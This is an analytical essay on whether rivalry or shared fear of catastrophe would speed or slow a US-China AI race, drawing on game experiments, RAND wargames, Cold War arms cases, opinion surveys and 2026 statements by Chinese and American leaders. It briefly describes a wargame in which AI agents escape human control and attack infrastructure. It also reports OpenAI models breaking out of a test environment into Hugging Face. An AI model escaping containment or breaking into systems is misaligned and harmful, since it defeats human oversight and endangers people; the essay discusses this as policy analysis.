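A little uncertainty does no such damage. Suppose players can give any amount and the target lies between €112 and €128. The group can make itself completely safe by giving €128, which leaves each player about €18.67. A player who gives €1 less adds a 5.6% chance of losing that money, an expected loss of about €1.05, which is more than the €1 saved. If the range is €110 to €130, full safety leaves each player €18.33, and giving €1 less adds only a 4.5% chance of losing it. The expected loss is then about 83 cents, so players gain by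 giving slightly less than they agreed, and the agreement starts to break down. Barrett and Dannenberg's later experiment found a similar threshold, with cooperation fairly robust when uncertainty was below it and very fragile when uncertainty was above it.

AI is almost certainly on the fragile side. Nobody knows the level of capability at which developers would lose control, and estimates differ enormously. A company considering one more training run can reason, usually correctly, that this run probably won't cause a disaster. This is a serious problem for the second claim, because a government could be convinced that superintelligence might kill everyone and still see little danger in the next step.

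In the models where a high catastrophe cost (C) makes rivals pause, the players know the chance of disaster. In the experiments, doubt about the threshold did more damage than doubt about the size of the loss. This suggests that research on where the danger begins could do more to slow a race than further warnings about how terrible a disaster would be. An agreed limit on capabilities would help less than a known threshold, because going slightly over the limit wouldn't by itself cause a disaster. Somebody would have to watch for violations and respond to them.

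The climate games lack an important feature of an AI race, competition for a prize. They also have more players than the contest between the United States and China. A prize would probably make cooperation harder, and having only two sides would probably make it easier, so it is unclear whether the games overstate or understate the chance of cooperation in an AI race. A better test would combine a winner's prize and a shared disaster in one game, and vary how much the players know about where the danger begins.

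### Officials and experts in imagined crises

The players in role-playing exercises may be people who would give advice in a real crisis. One of the longest-running exercises is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that began in 2018. Its players act as the American and Chinese governments and as developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Facilitators who reviewed 43 games found that races tended to destabilise the imagined world, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

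Intelligence Rising is useful for finding problems that a two-player model would miss, such as a conflict between a company's interests and those of its own government, but it is poor evidence about how likely those problems are. The designers decide what happens when players rush, so a game in which rushing ends badly partly reflects what the designers believe. The game also has no comparison group that plays without a rival.

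RAND has run several exercises in which participants play senior American national security officials and advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario opens with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

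This is a fairly direct test of how people respond to the fear of falling behind. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

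These are roughly the patterns that the models predict for people who believe in a high W or a high C. But the participants presumably brought their beliefs with them, so the exercise shows only that people who fear AI more give different advice, not that the same people would change their advice if they came to fear it more. The participants also argued over whether to believe the reports' technical claims at all, a step that most of the models don't include.

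A second scenario did change what the participants believed partway through. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, which RAND began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, investigators confirm that the attackers are AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading around the world.

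The participants' advice depended on who they thought was to blame. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

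This complicates the hope that a warning shot would bring rivals together. A disaster creates shared recognition only if both sides agree that AI caused it, and in the first days each might suspect the other. In the scenario, the truth came out after a week, but by then a real government might already have retaliated. The participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. So whether an AI attack leads to cooperation or war could depend on how quickly a government can work out where it came from.

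The switch towards cooperation is still one of the more encouraging results for the second claim, because it came from people with relevant experience, some of whom had held very senior posts. But the exercises take only two hours and need no preparation. The facilitators told participants that AI agents were out of control, which removed the doubt a real president would have to overcome. Nobody played China, so participants never found out whether Beijing would accept their offer or believe their account of what had happened. The AI had also already escaped when participants chose to cooperate, and working with a rival to contain a disaster is much easier to justify than holding back beforehand, when the disaster is still a forecast and the rival may be about to win.

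### Whether talk of a race makes people want one

Governments and companies also pay attention to public opinion, which the language of a race might influence. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, describes a survey experiment that tested this by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups of Americans and comparing their answers. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior security official. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. One quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

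The article about staying ahead did not noticeably increase support for investing in military AI. The warning with the Musk quotation reduced that support by 27% but did not significantly increase support for cooperating with China. The warning with the Hawking quotation changed neither.

Taken at face value, this means a warning about the danger can move opinion more than an appeal to national rivalry. But only one of the six comparisons showed an effect, and two articles about the same danger gave different results, so it could easily be chance. Everyone, including the people who saw no article, had also just read that a race was under way, so the experiment couldn't detect whether that news makes people want to speed up. The danger in the articles was war, not loss of control, and the public has learned a lot about AI since 2019.

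The post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a much smaller test, in which 42 members of a LessWrong chat group estimated how likely the United States and China were to take four cooperative steps. About half of them first imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. The sample was small and came from one online community, so it supports a conclusion about as tentative as the one in the title. Participants were also predicting what governments would do, rather than saying what they themselves wanted.

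In the 2019 survey, Americans weakly agreed both with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China. The two answers were almost uncorrelated, so many people evidently saw no conflict between them. Later polls show the same thing. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. Majorities supported stricter AI rules even if they made American companies less competitive, but majorities also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, but the survey didn't ask what they would give up for it. A politician could therefore find a majority for speed or for caution,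 depending on the question.

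## Cold War cases of feared gaps and recognised dangers

The officials in RAND's exercises imagined that a rival was pulling ahead, but the Cold War offers real cases of both the fear of falling behind and the fear of a shared danger. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officers believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and in October 1962 the two countries came close to nuclear war. These cases are few, and each outcome had several possible causes.

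### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955, American attachés at an air show in Moscow counted 28 Bison heavy bombers. Fred Kaplan writes in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, that Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. In 1956 the official forecast was that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the planes at the show were apparently the same ten, flown past in different formations. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of their other heavy bomber, the Bear, in service.

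CIA economists found the mistake in photographs of the planes' tail numbers. The numbers ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with nothing in between, so the factory was probably making Bisons in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. According to a White House memo, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the intelligence agencies expected in 1957 that the Soviets would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960, and a year later they cut that forecast to 100 to 200.

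By then there was something new to fear. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Kaplan writes that the Air Force essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" in its forecast and kept the number 500. The agencies made their first forecast of missiles ready on launchers in February 1960, nine months before a presidential election. Bird and Bird's collection sets it beside the number of launchers that analysts later established:

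| | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

In September 1961, satellite photographs and reports from a Soviet colonel spying for the West led the agencies to cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) concludes that in 1958 the Soviets decided to deploy only a few of their clumsy first missiles while they developed better ones. Meanwhile, Khrushchev boasted of mass production to look as if he was ahead, and his boasts helped to frighten the Americans into building more missiles.

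Several of the people who warned loudest about the gap stood to gain from it. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, worked for the company that made the Atlas missile. Symington hoped to run for president, and John F. Kennedy, who did run, used the gap against the Eisenhower administration. But having a motive for a forecast doesn't make it wrong. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had a motive to make low forecasts, and theirs turned out to be the closest.

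President Eisenhower wasn't very frightened. He had asked an aide what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap. But some of his evidence came from secret U-2 spy flights, so he couldn't use it to answer his critics in Congress.

The alarm sped up weapons programmes. Bird and Bird report that after Sputnik the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The build-up continued even after the alarm ended. Robert McNamara became defence secretary in January 1961, and recalls in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara* that it took him three weeks to find that the gap favoured the United States. He still recommended 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. The head of Strategic Air Command had asked for 10,000. By the time of McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), the country had those 1,000, plus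 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

McNamara explained that a missile force took about seven years to design and deploy, so he had to plan for what the Soviets could have by then, and that they built less than they could have. Fear of a present gap had become fear of a future one, which satellite photographs could not rule out. For the same reason, better information about who is ahead in AI might not calm people.

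The missile gap also gives some support to the claim that fear makes rivals less careful. The Air Force worried that Soviet missiles could destroy its bombers on the ground, so it began keeping some armed bombers in the air. Bombers on these flights crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, each carrying four hydrogen bombs, and both crashes scattered plutonium. The Air Force stopped the flights after the second crash. But the false forecasts don't fully explain the flights or the crashes. Kaplan notes that the Air Force liked the flights for its own reasons, such as pilots' morale, and the crashes came years after the missile gap had disappeared.

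McNamara believed that America's surplus eventually stimulated a massive Soviet build-up, which would mean that the United States helped create the threat it had imagined. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected that the Soviets would have 600 to 700 launchers by fiscal year 1968, compared with 4 in mid-1961.

Others doubt that one side's actions explained the other's. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that American restraint was sometimes followed by Soviet expansion. Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that McNamara's reason for not building a large missile defence was the growth of Soviet missile forces, so a rival's growth can lead to restraint as well as imitation. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, thought the Soviets built whether the Americans built or slowed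 down, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). In 1958, before McNamara took office, the Soviets had also chosen to wait for better missiles, so they would probably have built many of them anyway. Fear of a gap seems to have sped up the American side, but it is much less certain how far that sped up the Soviet side.

### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows what can happen when the feared rival drops out. IEER's *Always the Target* says that the European refugees who were central to the project joined above all to get the bomb before Hitler did. But Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, as Belfield (2022) notes in *Are you really in a race?*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the British learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany wasn't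 going to get a bomb, but they made little effort to tell the American scientists, and what they did say was not believed. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage.

One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the bomb project on moral grounds. He had convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. In March 1944, as he recalls in *Leaving the Bomb Project*, the project's director, General Leslie Groves, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed because he couldn't be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, as he explains in a passage from Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009). He left before Christmas, once he learned that they had given up on building a bomb. Security officers had a dossier accusing him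 of spying. Because he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving (Pugwash History, 2009), his resignation could not set an example for them.

The Manhattan Project didn't slow down after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the first atomic test followed on 16 July. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that its staff never worked harder to speed things up than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan.

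Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some thought the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on a German bomb. Fear of a gap was probably necessary to start the project, but by 1944 the project had enormous factories, tens of thousands of workers and another enemy to use the bomb on. An AI race might likewise continue even if the rival turned out to be far behind.

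Some of the scientists saw a shared danger. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that as their fear of a German bomb faded, many began to fear a nuclear arms race after the war. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had warned Rotblat of the same thing. But the people who saw the danger most clearly weren't making the decisions, and those who were making them were trying to win the war.

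After the war, supporters of an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb used inflated estimates of Soviet abilities to get their way, according to Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*. In the essay's account, slowing down would probably not have achieved much in the long run. Without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, and probably to several countries at about the same time. Nobody can check that, but it is a reasonable warning that a pause may close a capability gap without removing the danger. The value of the extra years would have depended on how governments used them.

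### Cuba, fallout and the test ban

In October 1961 the American government announced that it was well ahead in nuclear weapons, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. A year later, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, but many historians think he also wanted a cheap way to offset the American lead, since medium-range missiles in Cuba could partly substitute for the intercontinental ones he lacked. If so, the deployment resembles the gamble that Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for a capable laggard. The crisis ended after thirteen days. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

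Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements. Messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and on 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, the hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The crisis clearly led to the hotline, but it only partly explains the test ban. Negotiations on a ban had begun in 1958, after years of public alarm about fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb had exploded with more than twice the expected force and contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Researchers later found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in American children's teeth. Fallout did real harm, including to the countries that ran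 the tests, though far less than a catastrophe would have. Both governments also hoped that a ban would make it harder for other countries, especially China, to develop bombs. The crisis seems mainly to have made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to finish the negotiations.

A ban on all tests had stalled over how many inspections the Soviets would allow on their territory, so the treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing it. Time's *Defense* reported that McNamara told the Senate the treaty was a "product of Western strength" and that further progress depended on keeping that strength. It also reported his assurance that the country could still develop a 50 to 60 megaton warhead without any testing.

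The Cuban Missile Crisis didn't persuade McNamara that fewer weapons would be safer. On 5 December 1962, weeks after it ended, he advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it", according to a transcript quoted by Arms Control Wonk. He said the purpose was mainly to deter an attack. A greater fear of war gives people who think weapons prevent it a reason to build more.

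By 1967 he had changed his mind. At a summit that June he explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences would feed the arms race. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2021) quote him on "what an insane road we are both following". But neither side was willing to be inferior. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads that year, and the Soviet one kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 40,000.

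So the two governments accepted limits that left their relative strength largely unchanged. They gave up almost nothing to set up the hotline, and they could keep testing underground. Both agreements were still useful, since the treaty greatly reduced fallout and the hotline made an accidental war less likely. But they are weak evidence that recognising a shared danger can make rivals give up something they think they need to avoid falling behind.

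### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations suggesting that a nuclear war could cause months of cold and darkness. According to *Nuclear winter* (1988), burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would absorb sunlight but let heat from the ground escape into space. In the team's main scenario, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15 and −25 °C.

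Nuclear winter is the closest Cold War parallel to the claim that shared recognition of the danger could slow an AI race. Even if a country destroyed all its enemy's weapons in a first strike, its own people could starve in the cold its bombs caused. Some scientists call this "self-assured destruction", according to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

The American and Soviet leaders had both heard the warnings about nuclear winter. In a 1985 interview shown in a Retro Report film, Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and said that in a nuclear war "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". According to the physicist Frank von Hippel in the same film, Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. In December 1987 they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. People credit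 the attention to nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race, according to a paper from NIDS (2023), Japan's defence research institute.

There are good reasons to doubt that the nuclear winter research had much effect. Reagan had already said in April 1982, before it appeared, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Declassified documents edited by William Burr (2024) show him calling nuclear winter "theoretically possible", which does not suggest that he was convinced. People also often decide that a new danger supports what they were already doing, and in 1985 his Defense Department told Congress that the findings strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence.

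The timing also casts some doubt on the warnings' influence. Retro Report points out that some of the gravest predictions had softened before the leaders signed the treaty, because better climate models gave milder results. The warnings could still have had an influence, since leaders can keep believing an early warning after scientists have revised it, and the danger remained. A three-year study by 300 scientists, which Malone describes in *Nuclear Winter*, found great risks for "noncombatant and combatant countries alike", and a review reaffirmed this in 1988.

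Gorbachev had other reasons to want an agreement. Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had shown him what radiation from a single reactor could do. He also made his comments about nuclear winter afterwards, when saying that science and morality had guided him was attractive, so we can't tell from them whether he would have acted differently without the research.

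Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that nuclear winter, which historians have largely dismissed as a political movement, influenced debate in the United States and resonated in the Soviet Union. This may be roughly right. The idea gave people who already wanted fewer weapons a new argument, and it may have encouraged two leaders already moving in that direction. There is little sign that it changed how governments planned to fight. A 1988 study by several American agencies, included in Burr's collection, projected severe disruption of food production, yet Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, find that such consequences have remained "only incidental" to nuclear policy.

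Uncertainty about where the danger began may have been part of the problem. Sagan suggested that the threshold for a climate catastrophe might be around 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the superpowers had about 60,000 between them. Cutting a few thousand would therefore have left both sides above the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that it is hard to start cooperating when the threshold is uncertain.

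### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. According to the text in the Meselson Archive, the country would limit its biological research to defensive work, such as immunisation. Unlike the test ban, this decision abandoned a whole type of weapon, and Nixon made it without waiting for the Soviet Union. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. If his stated reason is taken at face value, this is the best case here of a government holding back because its own weapon might harm everyone, itself included.

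But the United States lost little by giving them up. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), which is sympathetic to Nixon, says that his National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that he would use them. Germ weapons were also much easier than nuclear ones for a small country to build, so the United States had an interest in discouraging all countries from having them. Nixon was also under pressure over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013), a case study from the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Center, finds a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes. According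 to the National Security Archive, neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentions the decision in his memoirs, so the memoirs don't help to separate these causes.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth only in 1992.

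Fear of a gap seems to have been one cause of the Soviet programme. Soviet scientists had persuaded the leadership that the country was falling behind the West in molecular biology, and that this could matter in war. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme. Prestige and money mattered too, because a large military project could bring biologists both. Most of this evidence comes from people who took part, and some of them had reason to present the programme as defensive.

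The ban on biological weapons helped make them illegitimate, and the United States seems not to have suffered for giving them up. Harvard International Review counts the ban among the Cold War successes that defused arms races, but the Soviet side of this race continued. The American renunciation was genuine and public, yet the Soviets still thought it was a trick. A government that slows its AI work alone may find its rival just as hard to convince, particularly since hiding an AI project would be easier than faking the destruction of a weapons stockpile.

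### How AI differs

These cases involve weapons that people can count. Once satellites could photograph the whole Soviet Union, they settled the question of the missile gap within about a year, because a large missile on its launcher is hard to hide. Photographs can't show what an AI system can do. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in a data centre, but a rival with fewer chips could have better algorithms. A mistaken belief in an AI gap could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

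People also knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and scientists could measure fallout in milk and teeth. A shared catastrophe caused by AI is still a forecast, based on arguments and on the behaviour of much weaker systems. It is more like nuclear winter, where the evidence came from calculations, experts disagreed about the size of the effect, and governments mostly carried on.

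A nuclear weapon also stays where it is until somebody launches it, so governments could build tens of thousands of warheads and focus their restraint on not using them. Hunter Ash argued that building superintelligence and using it are the same act. If so, that kind of restraint would come too late, and the superpowers' survival of a forty-year nuclear race offers little reassurance. Germs are closer to AI in this respect, because they can escape from a laboratory and some can spread from person to person. Germ weapons are also the only weapons in these cases that a government gave up completely on its own initiative.

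Because of this difference, shared recognition of the danger might do more to slow an AI race than it did to slow the nuclear arms race. McNamara could fear nuclear war and still think that more missiles made it less likely. A government that believed its own AI could escape its control would have little reason to think that building more of it was safer, unless it thought that a rival would otherwise build something worse.

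Commercial incentives make restraint harder with AI than it was with Cold War weapons. Missiles and anthrax earned profits for a few contractors but were of no use to anybody else, and Nixon lost little by giving up biological weapons he didn't expect to use. AI systems earn money and do useful work long before they become dangerous, so a government that held back would lose those benefits as well as a weapon.

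## How widely the danger is recognised, and by whom

Many people now say that AI could cause a catastrophe, among them prize-winning scientists, heads of AI companies and the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal. They may still disagree about whose AI is dangerous and when. Four beliefs are easy to confuse:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Our own AI could cause it. (A government that fears only its rival's AI has a reason to hurry.)
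3. It could happen soon. (A leader who thinks the danger is decades away can leave it to somebody else.)
4. Our rival believes these things too. (Otherwise it will probably race whatever we do.)

Surveys mostly measure the first belief, but shared recognition needs the second and the fourth as well.

### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had all published in leading AI conferences or journals. Asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", they gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% when the question was specifically about this happening because humans failed to control advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues note that,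 depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such disasters at least a 10% chance.

By the arithmetic in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, even a 5% chance of disaster turns the race into a trust game if disaster is at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. Many people would put extinction well above that ratio.

By 2023, researchers had come to expect advanced AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, their median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly was 5% each time. Between the last two surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. AI has changed a lot since then, so their views may have changed a lot too.

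Public statements became stronger over the same period. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by more than 30,000 people, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for the ban described earlier. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it.

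The signatures show that serious people hold this belief, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because nobody counts those who decline to sign. The three company heads signed the sentence about extinction but had not signed the call for a prohibition when it came out. Perhaps they thought the danger was real but their own companies were the safest builders, or perhaps they didn't want to stop. People with either view could sign a statement about "AI" in general.

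### What the public thinks

Roussel and colleagues cite three polls of Americans:

| Poll | Date | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that AI will cause human extinction | 43% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% |

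Each poll asked about something different, so together they don't show a rise from 43% to 64%. Roussel and colleagues say that the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64% figure, but it took place more than two years earlier and didn't ask about delaying superintelligence. The 64% figure also comes from an organisation that campaigns for a ban. People can want proof that a technology is safe, as most do with new medicines, without expecting it to kill them.

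ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that public concern about catastrophe had been growing before September 2026, but it gave no figures. Even a large increase in concern might not lead to support for a pause, since the American polls from 2025 described earlier found majorities in favour of both stricter rules and keeping the country's lead.

The public seems much more optimistic about AI in China. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the general population, and a question about products is weak evidence of people's views on extinction. But the gap is consistent with the Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which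 reports that many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western.

### What the Chinese leadership says

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article about an "intelligence explosion". It warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in such an authoritative outlet.

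The article is good evidence that the idea is now respectable inside the Party, but weaker evidence of a change in policy, since it doesn't call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" as "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than fast progress.

*Qiushi*'s website had published quite different opinions earlier in the year. In a June essay in Chinese, *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?*, Yang (2026) blamed panic about machines replacing humans on a poor understanding of the technology, and warned that such confusion could lead to strategic misjudgements. Yang regards AI as a tool with no independent consciousness. Zhong was much more worried in a July commentary, *Who Takes the Blame for AI That May Go Out of Control?* (2026), written after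 OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Zhong wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction.

But Zhong blamed the American approach, which leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and concluded that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. Someone could agree with all of this and still want China to build superintelligence first.

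Xi Jinping talks about control more than about catastrophe. At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, he said that AI must always remain under human control and that the faster it advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control need to be put in place, according to *Where Is AI Heading?* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese state media account. He repeated the phrase about human control in Washington in September. The phrase could refer to several things, including human control of weapons and Party control of information.

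Other officials' priorities suggest that the Party worries at least as much about order at home. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, Chen put social stability first, included deepfakes and influence operations among the threats, and didn't mention human extinction.

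Confidence in the state may also make loss of control seem less likely. The Straits Times article suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. A government that trusts this plan could agree that losing control would be terrible but still think it unlikely.

China has its own advocates of caution. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed. He told the Party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), that it was better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. This is close to the case for pacing, and the country's most important newspaper printed it. But Zeng is a researcher and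 doesn't decide how fast China develops AI.

### What Trump says

Donald Trump's remarks are harder to interpret, partly because he calls AI in general "super intelligence". According to ABC News, the White House said both governments had agreed to use the term. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's choice. Two leaders can therefore talk about "super intelligence" without meaning a system that far exceeds human ability.

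On 24 September 2026, before meeting Xi, Trump said of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that took this to mean he expected no new guardrails. That month he also told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

In November Trump sounded a little more worried. On the 19th he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In the same speech he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The next day he said he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs also quotes him saying that superintelligence "may be too super".

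Trump evidently believes that AI carries some risk. But his remarks don't make clear whether he fears loss of control or only misuse by criminals and terrorists, and they give no sign that he thinks American AI might be the cause. He could believe that AI has bad elements and still want to race as fast as possible.

### Whose AI, and how soon

The clearest warnings about a company's own AI come from people inside American companies. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over what he considered reckless risks, and one of the company's senior safety researchers put the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News. These people work where the systems are built, so they may know more than the public. But they are a small group, and many joined because they already thought AI was dangerous.

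In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a 10% risk over ten years is too low to slow purely profit-seeking firms. Employees who fear for their lives may therefore want to slow down long before their employers do.

Chinese developers also seem to expect rapid progress, but they talk about it mainly as a goal. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The same writer has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they may see a reason to hurry but not the danger that would make them stop. Believing that powerful AI is near probably speeds up a race unless people also believe that they could lose control of it.

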